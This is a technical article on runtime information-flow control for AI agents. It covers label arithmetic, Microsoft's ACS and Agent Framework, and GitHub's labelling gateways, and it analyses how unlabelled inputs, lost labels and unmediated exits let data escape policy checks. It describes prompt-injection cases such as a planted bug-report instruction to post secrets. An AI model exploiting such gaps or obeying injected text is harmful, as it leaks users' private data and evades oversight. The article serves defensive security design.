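# Where runtime information-flow control for AI agents stops: unlabelled data, lost labels and unmediated sinks

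## What does label checking promise, and on what conditions?

Information-flow control (IFC) is a computer security technique that uses labels that travel with data to restrict where the data may go and what it may influence. It dates from work on military and time-shared computers in the 1970s, and researchers have recently adapted it to AI agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys systems such as CaMeL, FIDES, SafeFlow and APPA, which differ in how they limit what the agent sees and how they track restrictions. In the designs relevant here, ordinary software, rather than the language model, checks the labels before the agent acts and decides whether to allow the action.

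### Agents, prompt injection and accidental disclosure

An AI agent here is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that read an inbox, search a database, post a comment or send a message. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that drives it. The software running the loop, called the host, sends the model the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model returns either text for the user or a structured request to call a tool. If the host carries out the request, it adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model produces a final answer. Because the model can only request tool calls and the host carries them out, software can intervene before a call runs.

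The model receives the user's instructions and the text of a stranger's email as one stream of tokens, which are small units of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from other content. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this weakness by putting instructions into a web page, document or email that the agent will read, and the model follows them as though they came from the user.

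Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, which covers prototypes the company built partly with GitHub, describes a case in which a stranger opens an issue in a public code repository and asks for information from a private one. A coding assistant working for someone with access to both can fetch the private material and post it as a public comment. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists the three conditions that make such theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The coding assistant meets all three, as does almost any agent that handles email.

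Data can also leak without an attacker. A model drafting a reply to one colleague may draw on something it read in a message from another. This can do as much damage as an attack, and a filter for malicious text won't catch it because there is no malicious text.

One response is to make the model more resistant to attack, through training or through filters on its inputs and outputs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, grants that such defences can substantially reduce successful attacks. But it argues that security should not rest on them alone, because persistent attackers keep getting past them. Human approval is the other common safeguard. Microsoft considers it a poor general solution because it scales poorly, people stop paying attention, and the agent loses the autonomy that made it useful.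 The company's rule of thumb is that an attacker or a model's own mistake can cause anything that a user's prompt can. If that is right, the limits on the agent have to be enforced somewhere the model's output cannot change them.

### The labels and the arithmetic

A label has two parts, integrity and confidentiality. Integrity is how trustworthy the data is, in the simplest case "trusted" or "untrusted". Confidentiality is who may read the data. Its simplest values are "public" and "secret", but a list of permitted readers is more useful. Public web search results are untrusted and public, while results from a corporate database may be trusted and secret.

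Agents rarely pass data along untouched. They summarise, merge and rewrite, so the system needs a rule for labelling the product. The combining rule is that derived data takes the most restrictive label among its inputs. Write I(x) for the integrity of an item x, with 1 for trusted and 0 for untrusted, and R(x) for the set of people who may read it. If the agent derives y from the items x₁ to xₙ, then:

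I(y) = min(I(x₁), …, I(xₙ))

R(y) = R(x₁) ∩ … ∩ R(xₙ)

One untrusted input makes the whole result untrusted. A person may read the result only if that person may read every input. For a message y going to a set of recipients S, the confidentiality check is:

allow the send if S ⊆ R(y)

This means every recipient must already be a permitted reader. The combined label is called the least upper bound, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each input's label. Adding an input can lower I or shrink R, but it can never raise I or expand R. An agent that reads widely will therefore have fewer and fewer options unless someone deliberately makes an exception. This build-up of restrictions is known as label creep, and making an exception by relaxing a confidentiality label is called declassification.

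A model processes its whole conversation at once, and the host generally has no reliable way to tell which parts shaped a given sentence, so the cautious approach is to assume that all of them did. The host keeps a context label, which combines the labels of everything the agent has read so far in the run, and updates it whenever a tool returns a result. Whatever the model writes next inherits this label. In the basic design that Costa and colleagues formalise, the user's own messages normally start out as trusted and public, and each later message can only make the label more restrictive.

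A policy engine then compares labels with rules and returns a verdict such as allow, deny or ask the user. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. Under the integrity policy, the agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data alone has influenced the choice of action and its arguments. Under the confidentiality policy, the agent may send information through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is permitted to read that information.

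The confidentiality policy alone does not stop a prompt injection, since untrusted text can still steer the agent, but it limits the harm to disclosures that the labels already permit. The integrity policy alone lets the agent send restricted data to new readers as long as no untrusted text influenced the decision, on the assumption that the user intended it. Microsoft publishes a sample policy of this more lenient kind for Teams messages. The engine allows the message if the context is trusted or if every member of the channel may already read the content, and otherwise asks the user. Two products that advertise IFC can therefore treat the same message differently.

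### The inbox example

An example from Microsoft illustrates the confidentiality rule. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One email, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about those figures but doesn't have permission to see them early.

Alex and Priya may read Priya's email, so its set of readers is {Alex, Priya}. For Marco's email the set is {Alex, Marco}. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes has the readers

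{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

A reply to Marco has the recipient set {Marco}, which is not a subset of {Alex}, so the agent must not send it on its own, though the engine can ask Alex whether to allow it. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, its readers would have been {Alex, Priya, Marco} and the intersection would have been {Alex, Marco}, so the agent could have sent the reply without asking Alex.

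This example involves no attack, and the engine never checks the reply for sales figures. The label depends on what the agent has read, regardless of what it then writes, so a reply to Marco proposing lunch on Thursday would also fail the check. So would a reply to Priya, because she is not among the readers of Marco's email. If the agent had opened and answered Marco's email before opening Priya's, the context label would still have been {Alex, Marco} and the reply would have passed. Ignoring the reply's content makes the check somewhat less convenient, but it also means the check doesn't rely on judgements about meaning, which an attacker can manipulate.

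### Where the theory comes from

The US Air Force asked a panel how people with different clearances could safely share one computer. The main idea in the panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), was a separate checker called the reference monitor. It compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that program's user may do. The panel required that nobody can tamper with the monitor, that it always runs, and that it is small enough to analyse and test completely.

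The panel concluded that if a system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard. This applies directly to agents. Anderson's example was GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the program relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check switched off. If the operating system is itself counted as the checker, then the checker had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to verify.

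In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder called the requirement that the check always run complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The requirement applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They also described a system named ADEPT that used the equivalent of a context label. It tracked the classification of all the input used to create a file and labelled the output with the highest classification among that input.

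However, access control has a gap, which Lampson (1973) described in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer who gives confidential data to a borrowed program authorized to receive it still needs to stop the program from passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson listed ways the program could do this. Some were obvious, such as writing a file or sending a message. Others were devious, such as encoding the data in the bill for its services or in the load it placed on the machine. He thought it unlikely that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every such channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

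The arithmetic of labels comes from Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Her model has a set of security classes, a relation → that states which class may flow into which, and an operator ⊕ that gives the class of combined data. If a program computes a value from objects of classes A₁ to Aₙ and stores it in an object of class B, then security requires

A₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Aₙ → B

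Under a few mild assumptions, these classes form a lattice, in which any two classes have a least upper bound. The trusted/untrusted pair and the sets of readers are both such lattices. Denning also showed that if each operation is secure by this test, any sequence of them is secure. An agent's host can therefore check one action at a time without predicting the whole run.

The proof covers only the operations that are checked. Denning excluded covert channels such as system load, and she wrote that the primary difficulty in guaranteeing security lies in detecting and monitoring all the operations that cause a flow. Checking a flow against the lattice correctly determines whether it is allowed, but the lattice doesn't help find flows.

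### The guarantee as a conditional

Costa and colleagues show formally that their labelled agent loop can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that confidential data does not pass directly into places an outside observer can see. The observer may still learn something from the agent's decisions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in the data for office-style tasks, their system FIDES stopped every attack when it had appropriate policies. With the policy checks off, every design they compared, including FIDES, let practical attacks through.

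Even with a sound policy and a faultless engine, the guarantee has the form "if these conditions hold, then no forbidden direct flow occurs". The conditions are:

1. Instrumentation: the host reports every relevant event to the policy engine, both the reads that bring data in and the actions that send data out or change something.
2. Labelling: the host attaches a correct label to each item when it arrives, and keeps that label as the agent stores, copies or hands on the data.
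3. Mediation of egress: everything that leaves passes the policy engine, with no path around it.

Instrumentation concerns what the host reports, while mediation concerns where data can physically go. A host might accurately report every tool call while a program started by one of those calls keeps its own internet connection. Conversely, every exit might have a guard, but the guard might check the wrong label because a read went unreported.

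Designers of recent systems state such conditions fairly openly. *Agenra* (2026) describes an authorisation monitor whose core functions have machine-checked proofs. The paper assumes that all relevant sends, writes, delegations and protected responses pass through a sink included in the system's model. It also gives an example of a correct monitor receiving bad input, in which a compromised directory returns the wrong address and the monitor correctly applies its lookup rule to that address.

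In *APPA* (2026), the safety of labels holds "by construction" whatever the model does, but only if its trusted base is correct. That base includes each tool's declared contract and the registered procedures that transform data. When a procedure supplies a label for an unannotated tool, *APPA* assumes that the label is at least as restrictive as a full annotation would have been. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the labels and the machinery that propagates them must also work correctly. The paper allows a reference monitor to consist of several enforcement points, such as a tool gateway and a network proxy, provided that together they cover every relevant action.

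According to *SPA* (2026), some newer systems replace the single lattice rule with detailed policies for individual tools. These policies can express constraints that a comparison of labels cannot, but the guarantee then also depends on each policy being correct and complete.

Products do not yet meet the conditions either. Microsoft offers label checking as an experimental feature in GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, with built-in policies for selected tools from GitHub's server. The company acknowledges that tool coverage is incomplete.

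### Why the engine cannot notice

Even a good policy engine cannot, in general, detect when a condition fails, as the inbox example shows. The engine computes its verdict only from the proposed action and the labels that the host reports.

Suppose the agent has read only Marco's email. The host reports the readers {Alex, Marco}, the agent proposes a reply to Marco, and the engine correctly allows it. In a second run, the agent has also read Priya's email, but that email came in by a route that the host does not report, or lost its label on the way. The host again reports {Alex, Marco}, and the agent again proposes a reply to Marco. Even if the two replies are worded identically, only the second can have drawn on Priya's sales figures. The engine has the same inputs as before, so it allows the reply, and the figures may go to Marco. A stricter policy does not help, because the inputs do not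 show that the agent read Priya's email, and any rule that blocks the reply in one run blocks it in the other.

An egress failure occurs when text leaves by a path that never calls the engine. Even if the context label is correctly set to {Alex}, the engine returns no verdict on that text.

If a call reaches the engine without a label, the engine can detect that the label is missing and refuse the call. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this kind of default, which denies permission unless there is a positive reason to grant it. But the engine cannot tell a wrong label from a correct one, and it cannot detect an event that nobody reported to it.

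People also notice it sooner when the host labels data too strictly than when it labels data too loosely, because strict labels stop the agent from working and somebody complains, while loose labels let it run smoothly. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that normal use does not reveal design errors that open unwanted paths, because it does not involve trying those paths. Lampson made a similar point about confinement, that a program that computes the wrong answer leaves evidence in its output, while a program that leaks generally leaves none. In the faulty inbox run, the engine's log would show a permitted message to a permitted reader. To find the error, an investigator would need a second record, independent of the host's own reports, of what the agent had read.

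## In current software, which part of the work is left to the host?

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification (ACS) is a policy engine for AI agents, and its documentation separates the engine's duties from the host's. Microsoft released ACS on 2 June 2026 as a module of its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, according to Futurum Group's *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization*. The Agent Control Standard, which another group launched six days earlier, is a separate project with the same initials.

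A developer who uses Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* writes a manifest, a configuration file that lists the policies, the points in the agent loop where they apply, and the agent's tools. While the agent runs, the host describes the current situation to ACS, which returns a verdict but never interacts with the tool itself. The project's README calls the host the "policy enforcement point" and ACS the "policy decision point".

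### Intervention points and snapshots

ACS defines eight intervention points. In the inbox example, the host would call ACS before Alex's session begins (`agent_startup`) and when Alex's request arrives (`input`). It would call again just before it sends the conversation to the model (`pre_model_call`) and just after the model responds (`post_model_call`). If the model requests a tool, the host calls ACS before the tool runs (`pre_tool_call`) and once the result is available (`post_tool_call`). The model and tool points repeat on every turn of the loop. The host would also call ACS just before the final answer reaches Alex (`output`) and when the session ends (`agent_shutdown`).

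At each point the host submits a snapshot, a JSON document with everything the policy might need. In its announcement of ACS, Microsoft gives as examples the user's identity and roles, the state of the conversation, earlier tool calls, the sensitivity of the data so far and any approvals. ACS takes the item to be evaluated, such as the arguments of a tool call, from the snapshot and adds what the manifest records about the tool. It can also run annotators, which are classifiers, language models or outside services that contribute evidence. The policy, usually written in an authorization language such as Rego or Cedar, then evaluates all of this.

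Microsoft describes ACS as deterministic, meaning that the same manifest, snapshot, mode and annotator outputs always produce the same verdict. A policy that reads only labels is therefore repeatable, but one that uses a language model as an annotator may give different verdicts if the model's answers vary.

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, the project's package page, sets out what each of the five possible verdicts requires of the host. After "allow", the host may proceed. After "warn", it may proceed but should record or show a warning. After "deny", it must block the action. After "escalate", it must send the action to someone for approval, or block it if no approval system is available. After "transform", it must replace the original item with the altered version supplied with the verdict, for example one with a secret removed.

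### One label's path through ACS

Suppose that Alex's company uses sensitivity levels instead of lists of readers, and that its policy treats Priya's email with the sales figures as "confidential", one level above "internal". A label check through ACS would then go as follows:

1. The mail tool returns Priya's email, and the host calls ACS at `post_tool_call`. The policy allows the result and attaches the result label "confidential" to its verdict.
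2. The host stores that label with the email.
3. The model drafts a reply to Marco and requests the `send_email` tool. The host gathers the labels of everything the model has read, writes them into the snapshot as source labels, and calls ACS at `pre_tool_call`.
4. ACS finds `send_email` in the manifest, where the developer has given it the clearance "internal". The policy compares the source labels with the clearance and returns "deny".
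5. The host does not run the tool.

ACS evaluates the policy in steps 1 and 4, and the host does everything else. Step 2 is the easiest to omit, because result labels are an optional part of a verdict. Microsoft describes them as labels "that the host can persist with produced data". If the host doesn't persist them, the source labels in step 3 are incomplete and the same policy returns "allow" in step 4.

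### What "stateless" and "fail closed" cover

ACS is stateless, so it keeps nothing from one call that could change a later verdict. This lets anyone with the manifest, the snapshot and the annotator outputs reproduce a verdict, and it lets a company move an agent from one programming language to another without rewriting its policies.

But ACS also has no record in step 4 that it returned "confidential" in step 1, so it cannot detect that the label is missing. It cannot detect a skipped check either. An engine that kept a history could at least flag a tool result that arrives without an earlier request to run the tool. ACS could do this only if the host included that history in the snapshot, and a host that skips calls may well keep a faulty history too.

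"Fail closed" applies to errors during an evaluation. Microsoft's *Tutorial 55*, which builds a small host around an email tool, lists malformed manifests, missing paths, failures in running the policy and invalid transformations as errors that produce a denial. In one exercise, the reader edits the manifest to read the tool's name from a field that doesn't exist, and ACS blocks the tool call. All of these errors occur after the host has called ACS. If the host never calls ACS, no evaluation takes place and the tool runs.

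A manifest can also leave intervention points without a policy. The manifest in Microsoft's announcement binds a policy only to `pre_tool_call`, and the one in the tutorial binds a policy before the tool and another after it. The tutorial's host calls ACS only at those two points, so an agent built on the same pattern would show its final answer to the user unchecked. The README does not specify the verdict when a host calls ACS at a point with no policy, so developers whose security depends on that behavior should test it.

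Missing source labels are harder to catch than a missing tool name, because the policy reads them from the snapshot. In Rego, a condition that refers to a missing value does not hold. A rule such as "deny if the source label exceeds the tool's clearance" therefore has no effect when there is no label, and the policy's default verdict applies. The tutorial's sample policy, which doesn't use labels, allows calls by default. If a developer added such a rule to it, a call without labels would pass and ACS would report no error. A policy that denies by default, and allows a call only after finding labels within the clearance, would block the same call. ACS comes with a shared library of label rules and a working example, but developers can write their own, so the outcome for an unlabelled call depends on the rules they choose.

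By default, ACS logs verdicts, reason codes and policy names but omits tool arguments and model output, to keep secrets out of the logs. An investigator can therefore see that ACS allowed a call, but not what the call contained. The logs also have no entry for a call that the host never submitted to ACS.

### A check that three services never called

Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes an omission of this kind in one of the company's own demonstrations, a banking support agent. The agent had a well-tested authorization check for deposit accounts, but when its developers later added loans, brokerage accounts and client records, the new services never called the check. That check was part of the agent's own code, not ACS, but the same omission would defeat any engine that relies on the host to call it.

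To find the gap, Microsoft generated test conversations from the written requirement that the agent verify authorization before it reads or changes sensitive records. It recorded the agent's tool calls to see whether a check came first. In a test of 72 prompts, the agent violated the requirement 8% of the time. A defensive instruction in its prompt reduced this to 6%, and an ACS rule reduced it to zero. The drop from 8% to 6% is a difference of about two prompts. Because the tests are synthetic, the figures don't show how common such gaps are in practice.

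The ACS rule also depends on coverage. It blocks a tool's result if the tool is on a list of tools that read records and the record's `risk_tier` field has a sensitive value such as "vip". If the field is missing, the value defaults to "standard", which is not sensitive. If the bank added another service, the rule would miss that service's records unless the developers added the new tool to the list and filled in the field.

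The Agent Governance Toolkit includes adapters for common agent frameworks, so developers don't have to write every host from scratch. The adapters build the snapshot, call ACS and enforce the verdict. They attach to each framework's existing hooks, so they can't report events that have no hook. According to *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party summary, the toolkit enforces its rules in Python middleware rather than in the operating system's kernel, and its documentation recommends running agents in separate containers.

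### Microsoft Agent Framework

Microsoft Agent Framework is a library for building agents, so it runs the loop that ACS leaves to the host. Its security module implements FIDES, the design by Costa and colleagues, as middleware (code that the framework runs around each tool call). After a tool returns, one piece reads the labels on the result and updates the context label. Before the next tool runs, another piece compares the context label with that tool's limits. If the call would violate those limits, the framework either blocks it or asks the user for approval, depending on the settings.

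A developer adds both pieces with one configuration object. The framework then stores the context label, performs the check and enforces the result, so the developer does not have to call a policy engine before each action. The developer still has to label the sources and set limits on the sinks.

For sources, Microsoft prefers a label on each item a tool returns, because one result may mix trusted and untrusted material. A developer can also declare one integrity level for everything a tool returns. If a tool has neither, the module uses the labels of the tool's inputs or a default label. The three confidentiality levels are public, private and "user identity", which covers things like personal data and passwords.

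For sinks, there are two limits. A tool can refuse to run once the context is untrusted, and it can set a maximum confidentiality for the context in which it runs. Microsoft demonstrates both with an agent that sorts bug reports in a public code repository. Its tool for posting comments accepts only public contexts, and its tool for writing files refuses untrusted ones. A stranger files a report with a hidden instruction to read a file of secrets and post its contents. The following table shows how the context label changes if the model obeys:

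| Step | Context label afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the bug report | Untrusted, public | Allowed |
| The agent reads the file of secrets | Untrusted, private | Allowed |
| The agent tries to post the contents | Untrusted, private | Blocked, because the tool accepts only public contexts |

The block in the last row depends on the "private" label in the row above, which came from the developer's code for the file-reading tool. The framework cannot independently tell that the file contains secrets.

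The documentation is less clear about tools with no declared limits. The file-reading tool has none, and in Microsoft's walkthrough it runs even though the context is already untrusted. Yet the configuration has a list of tools that are allowed to run in an untrusted context, which implies that other tools aren't allowed to. The file-reading tool isn't on the example's list. Declaring and testing limits on every sink would be safer than relying on either reading.

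By default, the module goes further than the walkthrough and hides untrusted results from the main model. The main model receives a placeholder and can call a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the hidden text. The summary is also untrusted and goes back into hidden storage. This keeps an instruction embedded in the text away from the model that can act, but it requires an extra model call and loses some detail.

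Microsoft acknowledges that labels are opt-in for each data source, and that label creep starts with the first untrusted item unless the developer removes that item from the context.

### GitHub's labels and Copilot CLI

Many agents discover and call tools on separate servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, the protocol has no built-in point where software checks a call against a policy before the call runs. Someone has to add one, either in the client, which is the host's side of the connection, or between the client and the server.

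Microsoft and GitHub began by adding labels to MCP messages. MCP allows extra metadata on tool calls and their results, and Microsoft puts its labels there. A label can cover a whole message or one part of it. In Microsoft's example of a Teams message, the call as a whole is labelled untrusted and public, while the text of the message is labelled trusted and readable by only two people. Clients that don't recognise the labels work as before, so the scheme is easy to adopt, but the labels restrict nothing until a client acts on them.

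GitHub's MCP server can attach such labels if the client requests them through a configuration setting. It labels files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. The integrity label therefore depends on where the text is stored, not on who wrote it. If a company's support system copies customers' complaints into a private repository, the server will label those complaints as trusted. Microsoft's bug-report example for Agent Framework instead treats every issue as untrusted, because the developer doesn't control who writes it. An integrity policy could therefore allow an agent to act on a private issue under GitHub's labelling but block it under Microsoft's.

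GitHub's server does not enforce anything. Version 1.0.4, from May 2026, included a label package, *ifc* (2026), whose documentation states that the enforcement engine "lives in a separate service". In that version, the package had only one labelling function, for the tool that returns the current user's profile. The latest version of the server's code does not include the package, but this alone doesn't show whether GitHub dropped the labels or moved the code elsewhere.

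GitHub Copilot CLI does act on the labels once a user switches on its experimental IFC mode. It maintains the context label itself, attaches it to each tool call, and asks the user when a call doesn't meet one of its built-in policies. The mode has gaps in its coverage of GitHub's own tools and does not yet support other MCP servers. If a developer also connects Copilot to a company chat server, the context label might correctly show that the agent has read a private repository, but Copilot would have no built-in policy for using that label to check messages sent through the server.

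### Two gateways

A gateway is a program that handles messages in both directions between the client and the tool servers. Microsoft released an open-source gateway so that developers can use labels with servers that don't provide them. For each tool, a developer describes the structure of the results, writes a Python function that derives the result's labels from the labels of the arguments, and writes or chooses a policy. Microsoft has done this for selected tools in its servers for workplace data such as email and Teams.

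This gateway adds labels, advertises policies and offers a tool that evaluates a policy on request. The client has to carry the labels from one call to the next, request the evaluation and follow the result. A client that ignores the labels can use the gateway as an ordinary connection.

Writing functions and policies for every tool takes work, so Microsoft also suggests using hints that MCP servers can publish about their tools. A client could always allow a tool that only reads and has no contact with the outside world. If a read-only tool does contact the outside world, for instance to search the web, the client could allow it only when all its arguments are public, since a search query can contain a secret. Destructive tools would always need the user's review. The client could also label results from the outside world as untrusted and results from tools that require a login as private.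 These rules need no code for individual tools, but a wrong hint from a server leads directly to a wrong decision.

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs AI agents as automated jobs on code repositories, has a gateway that takes on more of the work. Components called guards label each response, or individual items within it. The gateway tracks each agent's current label, so the host doesn't have to.

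Its labels are sets of tags. Write C(x) for the confidentiality tags of x, such as the name of a private repository, and T(x) for its trust tags. More confidentiality tags mean tighter restrictions, while more trust tags mean greater trust. The basic tests are:

allow a read if C(data) ⊆ C(agent) and T(agent) ⊆ T(data)

allow a write if C(agent) ⊆ C(destination) and T(destination) ⊆ T(agent)

An agent may read data only if it already has all of the data's confidentiality tags and the data is at least as trusted as the agent. It may write to a destination only if that destination has all of the agent's confidentiality tags and the agent is trusted enough to write there.

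The gateway has three modes, which differ in how they treat reads that fail the test. Suppose that an agent with no tags searches for issues and that three of the ten results come from a private repository. In strict mode, the gateway refuses the search. In filter mode, it removes the three private issues and returns the other seven. In propagate mode, it returns all ten and changes the agent's label:

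C(agent) becomes C(agent) ∪ C(data)

T(agent) becomes T(agent) ∩ T(data)

Because the agent has the private repository's tag, an attempt to comment on a public issue fails the test. All three modes block such writes. Propagate mode is the context label from the earlier examples in a different notation, so it also has label creep. The strict and filter modes avoid label creep because reading never changes the agent's label, but an operator must decide in advance which private data the agent will need.

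This gateway can withhold a result or refuse to forward a write without the client's cooperation because the data passes through it, but this applies only to traffic that the host routes through the gateway. An operator can also weaken the check in the configuration, for example with a wildcard tag that lets a destination accept data of any confidentiality.

### Who does what

Most of this software was unfinished in mid-2026. Microsoft warned that the interfaces and manifest format of ACS might change before general release. ACS is meant to be the policy layer of version 5.0 of the Agent Governance Toolkit. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* lists the toolkit at version 3.7.0, still in public preview. The security module of Agent Framework worked only in Python, with a .NET version planned.

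In all six systems, the labels come from code or settings that somebody wrote for particular tools or servers. The systems differ more in who stores the labels and who can stop a call:

| System | Attaches labels | Stores labels between calls | Checks labels | Enforces the verdict | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS | Host, sometimes using result labels from the policy | Host | ACS | Host | Public preview |
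| Agent Framework security module | Tool developer, with a default label as fallback | Framework | Framework | Framework | Experimental, Python only |
| Copilot CLI, IFC mode | GitHub's MCP server | Copilot CLI | Copilot CLI, for selected GitHub tools | Copilot CLI | Experimental, off by default |
| GitHub's MCP server | Server | Client | Client or separate service | Client or separate service | Optional feature |
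| Microsoft's labelling gateway | Gateway, through a function for each tool | Client | Gateway, at the client's request | Client | Open-source prototype |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows gateway | Guards in the gateway | Gateway | Gateway | Gateway | Version 0.1.16 or later |

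## What happens when data enters the agent without a label?

Somebody has to write the code or settings that label each source, and some sources will be missed. When data arrives without a label, the system has to apply a default label, which determines whether the missed source stops the agent from working or lets private data out.

### Entrances that tool-result hooks miss

Text can reach the model by routes other than tool results, so labelling only tool results can leave some text unlabelled. Microsoft's Agent Framework has three types of middleware. Agent middleware runs around a whole run, function middleware around each tool call, and chat middleware around each request to the model. The security module's labelling code is function middleware, so on its own it never handles text from a context provider, a component that adds material to the conversation without a tool call.

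A developer who wants complete labels has to account for at least these entrances:

- Retrieved documents. Many agents search a company's files and add the best matches to the conversation before the model runs, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If a context provider does the search, there is no tool result to label.
- Long-term memory. Notes from earlier runs often come back through a context provider as well. Restoring a whole saved session carries a similar risk, and Microsoft warns that restoring one from an untrusted source is equivalent to accepting untrusted input.
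- Attachments. The developer yungshinlintw (2026), in *[Python] Add agent-framework-azure-ai-contentunderstanding package*, describes an add-on that picks up a user's PDFs, images, audio and video before the run starts. The user chose to attach the file, but a stranger may have written it.
- Tool descriptions. The host sends the model a description of each available tool. With MCP, whoever runs the server writes these descriptions, and the host receives them before it calls anything.
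- Error messages. An exception can contain a file path, part of a record or text from a remote server. A host that labels successful results may still pass errors on as if it had written them itself.
- Servers that send no labels. Their results do pass through the hook, but the hook finds no label to read.

Microsoft worked on two of these entry points in November 2026, according to *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Releasebot's copy of the project's release notes. Two packages that run model-written code now remove tool exception details by default. A week later, version 1.26.0 for Python added an optional, experimental setting that lets applications classify messages from context providers. Applications that don't use the setting still depend on the framework's defaults.

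In ACS, a check at `pre_model_call` could cover retrieved documents, memory and attachments together, because by then the host has assembled the conversation. The policy could refuse to continue if any item had no label. But it couldn't work out the right label just from knowing that one was missing.

### What the Agent Governance Toolkit leaves out

According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, the Agent Governance Toolkit controls tool calls, access to resources and messages between agents, but not the knowledge agents consume. It does not verify where a retrieved document came from or whether the agent was entitled to it. It also does not enforce classification labels on retrieved text or record which documents influenced a decision.

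Microsoft gives the example of an agent that finds a confidential HR document with a search tool and then summarises it in a Slack message. The policy permits each action, so the toolkit allows both, and the confidential material reaches people who shouldn't have it.

The limitations document probably describes the toolkit without ACS, because it refers to version 4.0 as a future release and ACS is due to become the policy layer in version 5.0. With ACS, a policy could compare the HR document's label with the clearance of the Slack tool. Somebody would still have to label the document, and Microsoft recommends a separate classification layer that does this before the text reaches the agent. It also suggests restricting which domains an agent can send data to and blocking messages that match patterns for personal data. These measures work without labels, but a summary of a disciplinary case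 may not match any of the patterns.

Microsoft also says that if a developer adds the toolkit to an agent but forgets to load any policy files, the toolkit allows every action while its dashboard shows the agent as "governed". A strict mode instead denies any action without an explicit rule. However, strict mode concerns permissions for actions, so it would not have stopped the HR disclosure if the developer had written rules allowing the search and the message.

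### Why "untrusted" and "public" behave differently

A common default for unlabelled data is "untrusted and public". It sounds cautious, but only its first half is. Write U for the set of all possible readers, so that public data has R = U. If the context has integrity I and readers R, then reading an item with this default label changes them as follows:

new integrity = min(I, 0) = 0

new readers = R ∩ U = R

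Combining untrusted data with anything else makes the result untrusted. One unlabelled item, treated as untrusted, therefore makes the whole context untrusted and blocks any action that requires a trusted context. The system fails closed, and the blocked action draws attention to the missing label.

Combining a confidentiality label with "public" leaves the label unchanged, so when an unlabelled item is treated as public, reading it does not change the set of permitted readers. If the item was private, the system fails open and the confidentiality label contains no trace of the mistake.

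More generally, a default label d is safe for an item x if it is at least as restrictive as the item's correct label:

I(d) ≤ I(x) and R(d) ⊆ R(x)

"Untrusted" meets the first condition for every item, since integrity cannot be lower than 0, but "public" meets the second only if the item is public. In that case, the missing label did not harm confidentiality.

The tags in GitHub Agentic Workflows give the same result. An item with no tags adds nothing to the agent's confidentiality tags. It also removes all of the agent's trust tags, because the agent keeps only those that the item also has. An empty label in this notation therefore means "untrusted and public", even if nobody chose it as a default.

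### The inbox with one label missing

In the inbox example from Microsoft, correct labels leave Alex as the only permitted reader of anything the agent writes after reading both emails. Now suppose that Priya's email, which contains the sales figures, arrives unlabelled and counts as public. The calculation becomes:

U ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}

The engine therefore allows the reply to Marco, who can receive the figures early.

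The "untrusted" half of the default doesn't stop the reply, because the confidentiality rule depends only on readers. A policy that forbade sending any email from an untrusted context would stop it, but would also keep the agent from answering most of the inbox, since anyone can email Alex and the agent has to read a message before answering it.

A better default for this agent would make Alex the only permitted reader of unlabelled data. The combined readers would then be {Alex} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, and the engine would block the reply to Marco but let the agent answer Alex. This default is safe as long as Alex is allowed to read everything the agent fetches. That is true if the agent uses Alex's own account, but may not be if the agent uses a service account with wider access.

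The following table compares four defaults for an agent that works under its user's own account:

| Default label | If the unlabelled item is hostile text | If the unlabelled item is private | What the default blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted, public | Fails open | Fails open | Nothing |
| Untrusted, public | Fails closed | Fails open | Actions that need a trusted context |
| Trusted, user only | Fails open | Fails closed | Messages to anyone but the user |
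| Untrusted, user only | Fails closed | Fails closed | Both of these |

A system fails closed only if its policy checks the label. An untrusted label has no effect on a tool that accepts untrusted contexts.

### Which default does Agent Framework use?

Microsoft documents three rules for unlabelled data in Agent Framework, and they don't agree. Suppose that Alex asks about a customer and the agent calls a lookup tool whose developer forgot to label it. The tool returns private notes that include text from the customer, so the correct label is untrusted and private. Before the call, the context is trusted and public. The rules give these results:

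| Documented rule | Label on the customer notes |
|---|---|
| A content item without a label is trusted and public | Trusted, public |
| Unlabelled tool output is untrusted and public unless the developer changes the settings | Untrusted, public |
| If a tool declares nothing, its output takes the combined label of its inputs | Trusted, public |

The first rule makes sense for text that the developer wrote, and the third for a tool that only transforms its input, such as a summariser. But a lookup tool brings in new data, so the query's label is weak evidence for how the result should be labelled. Microsoft advises developers to declare an integrity level for such tools, but a developer who forgot to label the tool may well have forgotten to declare the level.

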